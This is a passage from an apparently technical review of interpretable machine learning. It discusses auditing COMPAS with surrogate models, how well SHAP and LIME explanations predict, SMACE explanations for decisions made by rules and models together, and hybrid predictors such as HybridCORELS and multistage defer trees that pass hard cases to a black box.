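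After subtracting the effect of age, they predicted the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. Boosted trees, an ensemble of small decision trees, had an error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. This may understate the dependence. If race were independent of the other features and split people into two equal groups, the improvement would correspond to a gap of about 0.24 between the groups' scores, as much as four years of age changes a young defendant's score.

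Correlated features cause another problem, because an additive model can shift an effect from one feature's curve to another's without changing its predictions much. Suppose neighbourhood matches race for nearly everyone. The mimic model might attribute a gap of 0.4 entirely to race, while the outcome model attributes 0.2 to race and 0.2 to neighbourhood. The audit would report a difference of 0.2 in the effect of race, even though the two models' predictions agree for almost everyone. Chang and colleagues warn that models that use few features can hide a racial effect in this way. Tan and colleagues keep race in both models because leaving it out would spread any bias among the features correlated with it.

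The outcomes must also represent the people the score is meant for. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate the difficulty, known as selective labels. A court can observe whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a detained one would have. Likewise, a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

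At Lending Club, this affects most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications in 2012, of which 53,367 (14%) became loans with a known result. Another 180,903 applicants had credit scores below 660, and none received a loan. An outcome model has no information about default in that range, so an audit of issued loans can't show whether the lender judges such applicants fairly. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone a model accepts turns out well. Refitting the model to those people alone pushes its slope to the largest value allowed, because rejected people have no recorded outcomes that could count against it.

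Even complete records may be biased. If half of each group reoffends, but police catch 40% of reoffenders in group A and 20% in group B, the recorded rates are 20% and 10%. A score that copied those rates would match the outcome model and pass the audit. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that past discrimination against African Americans may have biased the COMPAS outcomes. If so, the race gap they found could understate the problem.

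*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies that found COMPAS overpredicts reoffending by Black and Hispanic people and underpredicts it by White people. Comparing predictions directly with outcomes avoids the errors of a surrogate model, but not errors in the recorded outcomes. The paper also describes a court that required five written warnings with any COMPAS report, including one that the tool's proprietary nature prevents disclosure of how it calculates scores.

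The audit shows that the two fitted models treat race differently, given the features and outcomes in ProPublica's data. That is a good reason to investigate COMPAS, but Tan and colleagues say they can't identify the cause of any particular difference without further testing.

### High fidelity, poor predictions

Fitting the outcome model separately also avoids the common mistake of treating a faithful surrogate as a good description of the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions and, for comparison, a linear model to the actual costs. The table gives R², the share of variance a model explains.

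| Model | What it predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | the network's output | 0.92 |
| Neural network | actual costs | 0.87 |
| Plain linear model | actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | actual costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate matches the network well but predicts insurance costs worse than a linear model fitted without the network. The linear model is therefore the better choice for learning what drives those costs, though auditing the network requires the surrogate.

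The size of the shortfall is surprising. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the test data, the surrogate could fall 0.11 behind the other only if a linear function of the features accounted for 0.11 of the network's 0.13 unexplained variance. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² to about 0.98. The result may therefore be due in large part to an unusual network or to differences between the training and test data. The distinction between the two kinds of accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the shortfall.

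In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and tested them both there and on other districts. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest tenth. But its prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower in the richest tenth, where the network did badly.

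### Explanations scored as predictors

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how much of a model an existing explanation conveys. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves' values for a new person and compare the total with the black box's output. Distill-and-Compare fits its curves to match the score as closely as possible, but Selbæk and Hammer fit only a constant, so their result reflects the original explanation.

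Partial dependence produces curves directly. To find the height of the debt curve at $10,000, it sets everyone's debt to $10,000, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the black box's outputs. Getting a curve from SHAP requires averaging each feature's contributions over people with similar values of that feature. LIME's slopes can be averaged the same way after they are converted into contributions.

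The experiments used 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box. The table shows how well each predictor recovered the true outcomes in the classification tasks.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Curves from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.883 |
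| Curves from LIME | 0.845 |

The curves from SHAP predict outcomes almost as well as an additive model fitted for that purpose. Selbæk and Hammer take this as some support for combining an accurate black box with explanations, since users keep the black box's higher accuracy and lose little of what they could have learned from a readable model.

The close AUC figures make the explanations look better than they are. Measured against the black box's own outputs over all 13 datasets, the SHAP curves had an R² of 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54, so each missed at least a fifth of the variation in those outputs. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap in AUC to interactions, which additive curves can't show. If so, the explanations omit what makes the black box better than the additive model, and an applicant whose refusal depends on an interaction would get an incomplete account.

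An additive summary cannot fully capture the scoring formula 2a + b + 4ac, because the effect of a depends on c. If each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, this interaction accounts for 16% of the variance, so no sum of single-feature curves can have an R² above 0.84. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence curves reach this limit when features are independent. For a pure interaction, such as the product of two independent features that are each equally likely to be −1 or +1, both curves are flat and the limit is zero.

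An explanation can't score higher on their test for conveying an interaction, even if it contains some information about one. With a baseline of 0, a clean repayment record has a Shapley value of 2 for applicants with a steady job and 0 for those without. If half of the applicants have a steady job, averaging these values into one curve gives 1 for everybody with a clean record and hides the difference.

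The ranking of the methods also depends on the data. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on all five artificial datasets, where features are independent, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are correlated. With correlated features, partial dependence has the same weakness as marginal removal.

The accuracy lost by using an additive model also varies by dataset. Across Chang and colleagues' ten datasets, the best additive models had an average AUC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees that could learn interactions and higher than a random forest's 0.855. But on one set of intensive-care records, the random forest had an AUC of 0.860 and the best additive model 0.835.

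## How SMACE explains decisions made by rules and models together

Distill-and-Compare treats a risk score as entirely opaque because its auditor is an outsider. A company that explains its own decisions knows more, since its staff wrote the rules that turn the models' outputs into decisions. A phone company might have this policy:

if age ≤ 45 and churn risk ≥ 0.5, offer a 10% discount

Churn risk, the estimated chance that a customer will leave for a competitor, comes from an opaque model. Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues (2021), in *SMACE*, call this combination of rules and models a composite decision system. Companies use rules to enforce strict requirements, such as a minimum age, and to change a policy every quarter without retraining a model.

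SMACE (Semi-Model-Agnostic Contextual Explainer) reads the rules directly and accesses the models only through queries. The rules are the readable part of this hybrid, so they need no surrogate. Other tools don't use the rules. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) treats any mix of models and hard-coded rules as one black box, and *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) does the same with business decision services. An outsider who can't see the rules has to work this way, but the company would be discarding information it already has if it did the same.

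### Why LIME and SHAP produce ties

Lopardo and colleagues first tested SMACE on a rule that uses no models, with 1,000 artificial cases whose three features were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if all three conditions in the table hold, and 0 otherwise. The case being explained fails the first two conditions.

| Condition | Value | SMACE | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
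| x₂ ≥ 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| x₃ ≥ 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

SHAP and LIME give x₁ and x₂ the same contribution, although x₁ misses its cutoff by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.5. Lopardo and colleagues explain that the case is too far from the boundary for small changes to alter the outcome. That can't be the whole reason for SHAP's result, because SHAP replaces features with values from anywhere in the data.

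SHAP gives x₁ and x₂ equal values because of the symmetry axiom. A random case meets all three conditions with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, so v(none) = 0.16. Fixing either x₁ = 0.6 or x₂ = 0.1 makes v zero regardless of the other features, so the two features are interchangeable and each has an exact Shapley value of −0.087. Both values would be the same if x₁ were 0.51 or 0.99.

LIME ties the two features because it groups each feature's values into bins. Every value in x₁'s bin, from 0.5 to 0.75, fails the condition on x₁, and every value in x₂'s bin, from 0 to 0.25, fails the condition on x₂, so the outcome in both bins is 0. The average outcome in the other three bins is 0.16/0.75 for both features, so both coefficients are −0.21.

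The equal SHAP scores correctly measure how much each value lowered the chance of a positive outcome, but staff can't tell from them which condition was nearly met.

### From distances to contributions

SMACE's designers wanted a feature's contribution to be positive if it meets its condition and negative if it doesn't, and to be larger the closer the value is to the cutoff. The method has four steps:

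1. Rescale every feature and every model output to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values in the data.
2. Give each condition a contribution r, which is 1 minus the distance to the cutoff if the condition holds, and the distance minus 1 if it fails.
3. Run KernelSHAP on each model separately. Take the absolute values of the contributions and divide them by their sum, so that each model's shares add up to 1.
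4. Combine the results for each feature j:

e_j = r_j + Σ r_m φ̂_j⁽ᵐ⁾

The sum runs over the models m, and φ̂_j⁽ᵐ⁾ is feature j's share of model m. If feature j appears in no condition, r_j is zero. Step 3 uses shares because the models' outputs can have very different units, such as a probability for churn risk and thousands of euros for a customer's lifetime value (the revenue the company expects if the customer stays).

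Suppose the phone company's customers are between 20 and 80 years old, and one customer is 42 and has a churn risk of 0.7. His age is three years inside the limit, or 0.05 on the scaled range, so r is 0.95 for age. If churn risks run from 0 to 1, his risk is 0.2 inside the cutoff, so r is 0.80 for churn risk. KernelSHAP finds that his age added 0.1 to an average churn risk of 0.3, and his call volume added 0.3. Age therefore accounts for a quarter of the increase over the average, and call volume accounts for the rest.

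| Feature | From the rule | Through churn risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.95 | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Call volume | 0 | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 | 0.60 |

The totals rank the features but don't divide up a probability as Shapley values would. They add up to 1.75, the sum of the two r values, which has no meaning of its own.

Lopardo (2021), in *Explainable AI for business decision-making*, a master's thesis on an earlier version of SMACE, argues for measuring how far each value is from its cutoff, using the example of two customers who meet the same conditions and get the same offer. Both have a scaled churn risk of 0.6, above the cutoff of 0.5. Their lifetime values are 0.4 and 0.75, both above the cutoff of 0.3. A list of the conditions met would be identical for both customers, but a fall of just over 0.1 in lifetime value would downgrade only the first customer's offer. SMACE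 gives lifetime value a contribution of 0.9 for the first customer and 0.55 for the second.

The thesis also distinguishes staff, who know the policy and can use the contributions of churn risk and lifetime value directly, from customers, who need an explanation in terms of their own details. The Python package *SMACE* can show the rule contributions and each model's shares separately. For anyone allowed to see the policy, this is probably clearer than the total, because "churn risk 0.80, three-quarters of it from call volume" separates the rule contribution from the model's share, while 1.15 combines them.

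SMACE uses most of its computation to query the models. According to Lopardo and colleagues, KernelSHAP needs 1,000 queries per feature for each model, so one explanation involving two models with 15 features each takes 30,000 queries.

### The comparisons with LIME and SHAP

In a second test of the same rule, x₁ is 0.51 and just misses its cutoff, while x₂ and x₃ are exactly on theirs. SMACE gives −0.99, 1.00 and 1.00. SHAP gives −0.29, 0.12 and 0.03, which also shows that x₁ fails its condition, but not how narrowly. LIME gives x₃ a contribution of −0.20 even though x₃ meets its condition. This is the error LIME makes with step functions, since four-fifths of the bin containing x₃'s value of 0.2 fails the condition.

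Apart from LIME's wrong sign, these tests mainly show that SHAP and LIME don't measure closeness to a cutoff, which neither was designed to do. Lopardo and colleagues therefore ran a further check on three realistic systems. For 100 cases that failed the rule, they randomly changed the features that each method gave a negative contribution, did this 1,000 times, and counted how often the altered case met the rule. A method does well if it finds the features that need to change.

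- For a cancer treatment policy with one model and 30 continuous features, SMACE did best throughout.
- For a policy on suspicious payments, where the conditions on input features mattered much more than the model, SMACE and SHAP did equally well.
- For a phone company's retention offers, where many of the models' inputs were categories such as payment method, the error bars of all three methods overlapped.

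SMACE had an advantage in this check because it used the rules directly, while SHAP and LIME had to infer them from outputs. A fairer comparison would include a plain list of the failed conditions, which anyone with the policy can write without an explanation method. The main text describes the 100 cases as random, but according to the supplement they were the ones nearest the decision boundary, so the results may not hold for cases that fail by a wide margin.

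### What the absolute values hide

Step 3 discards the direction of a feature's effect inside a model. Suppose the average churn risk is 0.5 rather than 0.3, and the 42-year-old's age lowers his risk by 0.1 while his call volume raises it by 0.3. His churn risk is still 0.7, and the shares are still a quarter and three-quarters. SMACE again credits age with +0.20 through churn risk, although his age made him less likely to meet that condition.

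One of Lopardo and colleagues' own examples has this problem. The rule requires x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.6, m₁ ≥ 1 and m₂ ≤ 600, with two linear models:

m₁ = x₂ + 2x₃

m₂ = 700x₁ − 500x₂ + 1000x₃

For the case in the table, m₁ is 0.9 and m₂ is 770, so all four conditions fail.

| Feature | Value | SMACE | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | −1.03 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | −1.73 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
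| x₃ | 0.4 | −0.54 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At 0.4, x₃ is below its average of 0.5, so it lowers m₂, which is the direction the rule requires. The small positive contributions from SHAP and LIME describe x₃ better than SMACE's negative one. Lopardo and colleagues call the negative sign correct because x₃ matters a lot to m₂ and m₂ fails its condition. They also write that every feature with a negative contribution has to move to change the decision, but here the decision can change while x₃ stays at 0.4. If x₁ falls to 0.5 and x₂ rises to 0.6, then m₁ becomes 1.4 and m₂ becomes 450, and the case meets the whole rule.

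Restoring the signs isn't enough to fix this. The thesis version kept the signs and divided each SHAP value by the standard deviation of the model's output. In one example, a customer got no retention offer partly because his churn risk of 0.35 was below the required 0.5. Having two children lowered his estimated risk, which made an offer less likely. The thesis formula multiplied a negative rule contribution by a negative SHAP value and gave children a total of +0.34. The published formula would give about −0.19, which has the right sign.

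A better fix would be to keep each share's sign, multiply the share by the size of r_m, and flip the sign of the result when the condition sets a maximum. For x₃ in the table, this gives about −0.32 through m₁, where a low x₃ hurts, and +0.25 through m₂, where it helps. The total of −0.07 is much closer to the truth than −0.54.

### Rules that SMACE can't handle

SMACE assumes that rule conditions use only numerical values, that each condition involves only one feature or model output, and that no model uses another model's output.

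The first assumption is the most restrictive, and the thesis calls it a major limitation. A phone company may want to offer a discount only to customers who pay by direct debit, but there is no obvious distance between direct debit and a credit card. A current example is the system in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which uses a written rubric to set the urgency of incoming messages. The rubric's conditions include the type of act and whether the message contains an injunction. An injunction raises the urgency to at least level 3. The system combines the model's probabilities for these conditions according to the rubric, so a 0.9 probability of an injunction means at least a 0.9 probability of level 3 or above. An analyst could set the injunction's probability to zero and recalculate the urgency without querying the model again. Like SMACE, this method uses the known structure, but it needs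 no distances.

Lopardo and colleagues suggest replacing each category with a number, such as the average outcome among customers in that category. That would let SMACE run, but a customer can't move gradually from one payment method to another, so closeness to the cutoff would be hard to interpret.

The second assumption excludes a bank's rule that a loan may not exceed five times the income a model estimates, because the condition compares a feature with a model's output. The bank can work around this by defining the ratio of loan to estimated income as a new model with a cutoff of 5, since the package accepts as a model any function of the original data that returns a number. The drawback is that KernelSHAP then treats a division that people could read directly as part of a black box.

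The same method works for models that feed other models if the analyst can query the whole chain, but often she can't. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose model uses a credit score from another company's model. SMACE can treat the score as an ordinary input, but its explanation then doesn't cover what went into the score.

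DeepSHAP passes contributions back through the chain of models. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 50 points lower than a reference applicant's, and the bank finds that this difference adds 0.2 to her estimated chance of default. The credit agency attributes 30 of the 50 points to missed payments and 20 to card balances. DeepSHAP then attributes 0.2 × 30/50 = 0.12 of the increase to missed payments and 0.08 to card balances. It averages such results over many reference applicants. Neither company has to show the other its model, but each has to explain its own. DeepSHAP's standard tools for explaining neural networks and trees use the models' internals.

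A policy rule is a small decision tree, so DeepSHAP could in principle cover SMACE's setting too. It would keep the signs of the contributions, which would add up to a change in the outcome, but failed conditions would again be tied.

### Is closeness to a cutoff the same as importance?

Whether SMACE's ranking is useful depends on the question being asked. To get an offer, the customer with two children had to be at most 50 years old, have a lifetime value of at least 500 and a churn risk of at least 0.5, and exceed minimums for total usage and local calls. He failed the conditions on churn risk, total usage and local calls. The thesis version of SMACE nevertheless ranked age first, with a contribution of +0.85, because at 49.43 he was only just young enough. This ranking is useful to an employee who wants to know which conditions are about to change, but it is a poor answer to a customer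 who asks why he got no offer.

Among failed conditions, SMACE gives the most weight to the one that came closest to being met. This order may suit someone looking for the easiest condition to meet, but it would need to be reversed to show the biggest obstacle first.

Distances also depend on the most extreme values in the data. The policy on suspicious payments requires an amount of at least 1,000. If the largest payment on record is 10 million, a payment of 2,000 has a contribution of 0.9999 and one of 50,000 has a contribution of 0.995. Both payments appear to be right at the cutoff, although the larger one is fifty times the minimum.

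Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that importance weights are a poor way to explain decisions at all. In one of their examples, a system acts when this score is at least 1:

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

All three features equal 1, so the score is 22, and with a baseline of 0 their Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. But A₃ can't affect the decision, because it adds to the score only if A₁ or A₂ is present, and either one is enough to reach the cutoff of 1. SMACE would make the same mistake of giving A₃ the largest share of the score, 10/22, because its shares describe the model's output and not whether that output reaches the cutoff.

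The Shapley values for the decision itself are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly exclude A₃. But as with the two ferry sentences, they would be the same if the system needed both A₁ and A₂ instead of either one.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead look for sets of features that reverse the decision when replaced by reference values, and that contain no smaller set with the same effect. Their method works with any number of models because it only needs the system's final decisions. If the average customer is 50, replacing the 42-year-old's age with the average breaks the age condition and loses him the discount. In the original example, replacing his call volume with the average lowers his churn risk to about 0.4, which also loses him the discount. Either change alone is therefore enough to reverse the decision, which the totals of 1.15 and 0.60 don't show. The explanation still depends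 on the reference values. If the average customer were 43, replacing his age wouldn't lose him the discount, and the explanation would include only call volume.

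## Predictors that use a black box only where simple rules fail

In the systems that SMACE explains, people write rules that combine the outputs of black-box models, so any decision that depends on one of those outputs, such as churn risk, involves a black box. A hybrid predictor learns its rules from data and uses the black box only for inputs that no rule covers. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) compares this to a hospital where nurses and junior doctors diagnose patients with textbook symptoms and call in experienced specialists for the rest.

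A bank could apply two rules before it uses its loan model. The first refuses anyone with three missed payments in the past year. The second approves anyone with little debt and at least five years in work. The model decides all other applications. If the rules decide half of all applications, the predictor's coverage is 50%. Wang and several later authors call this share transparency.

When a rule covers an applicant, it is the exact reason for the decision rather than a surrogate's approximation, though it may still be a bad reason. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, call such an explanation sufficient, because any two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. LIME's coefficients don't guarantee this. The full reason can be longer than the rule, since an applicant reaches the second rule only if the first doesn't apply to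 her.

For a deferred applicant, the rules explain only why she was deferred. The 23-year-old with two years in work and a score of 0.41 matches neither rule, and explaining her score still requires an attribution method, with its assumptions about removal and baselines. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, therefore describe their predictor as a step before an explainer. The analyst should send altered copies of the application straight to the loan model. If she sends them to the whole predictor, a copy with more years in work might match a rule, and the decision would then come from that rule instead of the loan model.

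### Trading errors for coverage

Suppose the bank checks four possible rules against 1,000 past applications, and the loan model gets 900 of them right. Each row below excludes applicants covered by an earlier row.

| Rule | Applicants | Rule's errors | Loan model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three missed payments: refuse | 200 | 8 | 10 |
| Little debt, five years in work: approve | 300 | 15 | 12 |
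| Income above the median: approve | 250 | 50 | 28 |
| Everyone else: refuse | 250 | 90 | 50 |

The first rule is slightly better than the model on the applicants it covers, and the second is slightly worse. The last two make far more errors than the model. To choose how many rules to use, most of these methods minimise some version of

error rate + λ × (number of rules) + β × (share of inputs deferred)

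Here λ is the penalty for each rule and β is the penalty for deferral. Wang's version subtracts a reward for coverage instead of adding a penalty for deferral, which leads to the same choice. In the next table, λ is 0.001 and the objective is multiplied by 1,000, so one unit equals one error.

| Rules used | Coverage | Accuracy | Objective, β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
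| none | 0% | 90.0% | 110 | 150 | 200 |
| first | 20% | 90.2% | **107** | 139 | 179 |
| first two | 50% | 89.9% | 108 | **128** | 153 |
| first three | 75% | 87.7% | 128.5 | 138.5 | **151** |
| all four | 100% | 83.7% | 167 | 167 | 167 |

At β = 0.05, the bank accepts up to five extra errors for every 100 applicants it moves from the model to the rules, if we ignore the small penalty for the rules themselves. It therefore uses two rules, which cover half of the applicants and add one extra error in 1,000.

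Overall accuracy is 89.9%, but the rules make 23 errors on 500 applicants (4.6%), while the model makes 78 on the other 500 (15.6%). The deferred cases are harder, so applicants who get no readable reason also get less reliable decisions.

### Hybrid rule sets

Wang's hybrid rule sets contain one set of rules for positive cases and one for negative cases. In an example trained on data from heart patients, the positive rules predict heart disease for anyone under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, and for anyone with a certain combination of cholesterol and two other test results. A negative rule then predicts no heart disease for the remaining patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of the fourth type, and the black box classifies everyone else.

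Wang's algorithm trains a rule set by starting with the black box alone and repeatedly adding or removing a rule. It sometimes accepts a change that worsens the objective, which helps it escape poor solutions, but it accepts such changes less often as the search continues. The black box stays fixed throughout, and the algorithm needs only its outputs and the true labels for the training data. Wang and Lin point out that the owner of a confidential model can therefore take part without revealing how the model works.

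Wang first looked for coverage that did not reduce accuracy. The table gives the highest such coverage for each dataset, as a range where Wang tested three black boxes.

| Task | Coverage with no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Credit card default | 89–91% |
| Reoffending after prison | 65–82% |
| Survey of juveniles exposed to violence | 61–82% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 43% |
| Hospital readmission of diabetes patients | 10–26% |

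None of these models used more than five rules. For the juvenile survey, one rule with three conditions covered 78% of the cases. The figures are probably a little optimistic, because they are the best test-data results among many settings. How much of the black box the rules could replace also varied by task, and it was little for diabetes patients.

A second application shows that accuracy can fall when rules cover more cases. A medical crowdfunding company wanted to predict which appeals would raise less than 10% of their target. A neural network that used data from an appeal's first week was 96% accurate. Wang restricted the rules to facts available at launch to give an early warning. Seven rules covered 82% of the appeals, but overall accuracy fell to 77%. If the network was also 96% accurate on the appeals it still decided, the rules were right only about 73% of the time.

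Those rules are at least easy to criticise. One predicts that every appeal launched before the 18th of the month will fail, but the day of the month seems a poor reason to expect failure. It also makes another rule redundant, because that rule applies only to appeals launched before the 6th.

Wang and Lin extended the framework to linear models, using thresholds on a readable linear score to determine which inputs the linear model decides. They also proposed plotting the best accuracy at each level of coverage, from the black box alone to a fully readable model.

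### Optimal rule lists with HybridCORELS

A random search makes coverage hard to control. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, retrained hybrid rule sets with different random seeds and found that the same settings could give very different coverage. On census income data, coverage jumped from 0 to 50% around one value of β. Companion rule lists, a later method that returns several models from each run, reduced the problem, but in half of the runs on the same data, a user who wanted at least 25% coverage still had to accept about 50%.

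Randomness is only part of the cause. In the bank example, the best coverage jumps from 20% to 50% as β passes about 0.013, and no value of β gives a best coverage in between. A user who cares about coverage would do better to set it directly than to adjust β.

Ferry and colleagues' method, HybridCORELS, adapts CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list by extending lists one rule at a time. CORELS calculates the best result that any extension of a list could achieve, and discards the list if that is worse than the best found so far. HybridCORELS adds a minimum coverage and rejects any list that falls below it on the training data. In tests of one version, coverage on new data was very close to the required level.

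The method has two versions, which differ in what they train first:

- HybridCORELS-Post starts with a finished black box and finds the best rules to put in front of it. Because the algorithm knows the black box's errors, it can choose rules that correct some of them.
- HybridCORELS-Pre finds the rules first, on the assumption that the black box will get every remaining case right except those with identical features and different labels. It then trains the black box with extra weight on the cases that the rules don't cover.

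The optimality guarantee for HybridCORELS-Post holds for one set of black-box predictions, one training set and one collection of candidate rules. The experiments used at most 300 candidate rules, each with one or two conditions. A better rule may exist outside this collection, and the best list for the training data may not be the best for new data. The guarantee also requires the search to finish, and Ferry and colleagues limited each run to an hour. For HybridCORELS-Pre, the guarantee covers only the accuracy the predictor would have with a perfect black box.

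Training the black box last lets it specialise in the cases the rules don't cover. With a moderate setting, an error on an uncovered case counts 2.7 times as much as an error on a covered one. Specialisation raised the black box's accuracy on uncovered cases by up to 2.3 percentage points, but too much of it caused overfitting when few cases were left. Training the black box last also requires the right to retrain it, so an outsider with only query access has to use HybridCORELS-Post.

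On two census datasets, HybridCORELS reached about 70% coverage with the same accuracy as the black box alone. One list for predicting employment has four rules:

1. Older women: not employed.
2. Husbands or wives of the householder, without a disability: employed.
3. Older native-born people: not employed.
4. Householders without a disability: employed.

This predictor, which used a black box for everyone else, had 73.0% coverage and 73.7% accuracy. A reader can see at once that the first rule depends on sex and can object to it, but the same dependence could be hard to find in the black box.

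### Can fewer black-box decisions improve accuracy?

On the COMPAS data, some hybrid predictors were more accurate than the black box alone. One used three rules about age and prior crimes to cover 42.7% of defendants and had a test accuracy of 68.1%. Ferry and colleagues relate this to a theorem about how well hybrid predictors generalise to new data.

Suppose the rules come from a family of |H_s| possible models and the black box from a much larger family of |H_c|. Suppose also that the region the rules should cover is known, that its coverage is C, and that some hybrid in these families makes no errors at all. After training on M examples, the probability that the predictor's true error rate exceeds ε is then at most about

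|H_c| × ((1 − C)e^(−ε) + C)^M + |H_s| × (Ce^(−ε) + 1 − C)^M

The full bound also has two corrections for samples in which all M examples go to the rules or all go to the black box, and these become negligible as M grows. The bound's first term is the risk that the black box learned something wrong, and the second is the same risk for the rules. Raising C gives the rules more examples and the black box fewer, so the second term shrinks while the first grows. The bound is therefore tightest at some coverage between 0 and 100%. Ferry and colleagues call this coverage a "sweet spot". A larger family of black boxes lowers it, because the black box then needs more data.

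Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose and that the optimal coverage under it doesn't indicate the best coverage in practice. The COMPAS result is also far from the theorem's assumptions, since a predictor with 68% accuracy is not close to error-free. Coverage is therefore best chosen by comparing several levels on held-out data.

### Trees that defer in stages

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule list with a sequence of small decision trees. Each leaf of a defer tree either gives a prediction or defers the case to the next tree, or to the black box if the tree is the last one. One example, for a bicycle-sharing dataset, has two trees with 13 leaves in total. Two leaves of the first tree pass cases to the second, and three leaves of the second pass them to the black box.

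A single defer tree T minimises

τ × (leaves − 1) + Σ w_i × (error_i + η × deferral_i)

where τ is the price of a split, η is the price of a deferral, and w_i is the weight of training example i. The terms error_i and deferral_i are 1 if the predictor gets example i wrong or defers it, and 0 otherwise.

If the first tree is already optimal, growing it further doesn't help, because any extra split adds more complexity than its benefit justifies. A second tree can still help because it treats all the deferred cases as one group. If two leaves defer and the same split would be useful in both, the first tree would need that split twice, while the second tree needs it only once.

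Adding trees creates a risk of overfitting. A black box can look unusually accurate in a region only because it has memorised the training examples there. Simple trees can't match that accuracy, so they defer the cases on which the black box is least trustworthy. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's test error on deferred cases could be more than ten times the readable part's error on the rest. Some of the difference arises because deferred cases are harder, but Heile and colleagues still treat generalisation on these cases as a substantial problem.

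Their remedy is to keep using the other examples, with lower weights. A deferred example has a weight of 1. Any other example has the weight

w = (1 − μ)(1 + distance)^(−γ)

The distance is the smallest change that would cause the example to be deferred, measured in percentile ranks and added up over the features. If a tree defers everyone whose income is between the 30th and 60th percentiles, an applicant at the 80th percentile is at a distance of 0.2. With μ = 0.5 and γ = 2, her weight is 0.5 × 1.2^(−2), or about 0.35. Applicants closer to the deferred region get more weight because they are more likely to resemble the people in it.

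Training then repeats these steps:

1. Train the black box with the current weights, which are all 1 at the start.
2. Fit a defer tree as if every deferral went to that black box.
3. Add the tree to the sequence and find the cases that all the trees so far defer.
4. Recalculate the weights around the new, smaller deferred region.

The algorithm stops when no cases remain, the deferred group stops shrinking, or the sequence reaches its maximum length. If the sequence reaches that length, the algorithm trains the black box once more with the final weights.

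The full method therefore requires training the black box as well as querying it. The bank could use it on a model that it trains itself, but not on one that it rents from a vendor. The bank could still fit trees in sequence to the vendor model's fixed outputs, but that model would not specialise in the deferred cases.

Heile and colleagues used XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees, as the black box. Their main comparison covers 17 datasets, but on 11 of them a single tree that never defers was already within two percentage points of XGBoost. The other six are the harder test:

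| Dataset | Single tree, no deferral | Defer trees, at most 25% deferred | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Magic | 85.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Spambase | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |

On five of the six datasets, the defer trees came within one point of XGBoost while giving readable decisions for at least three-quarters of the cases. On Rl, they closed only about half of the gap. Across a larger set of 25, they needed to defer about 40% of cases to get within two points of XGBoost on every dataset. None of the earlier hybrid methods did this without deferring most cases.

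The readable part stayed small. When up to half of the cases were deferred, the average number of splits per case was at most 7.5 on every dataset. The final, specialised black box was usually not much simpler than the original. The original had at most 1.55 times as many leaves on nine of the ten datasets, but about twelve times as many on the tenth.

### When clever tree construction helps little

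Heile and colleagues optimise each tree with deferral in mind. Schwartz and colleagues tested whether that effort is worthwhile for a single tree with a fixed black box, by comparing three algorithms:

- PI-Branches searches for the best possible tree, including its deferrals.
- PI-CART builds a tree one split at a time, and takes the black box's errors into account when it chooses each split.
- CART-and-convert builds an ordinary tree with the standard CART algorithm, ignoring the black box, and then decides which leaves should defer.

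In the conversion, a leaf defers to the black box if the black box's errors, plus a penalty of λ per case, total less than the errors of the leaf's majority label. Suppose a leaf contains 100 applicants, the majority label is wrong for 20 of them, and the black box is wrong for 8. At λ = 0.10, the total for deferring is 8 + 10 = 18, so the leaf defers. At λ = 0.15, the total is 8 + 15 = 23, so the leaf keeps its own label.

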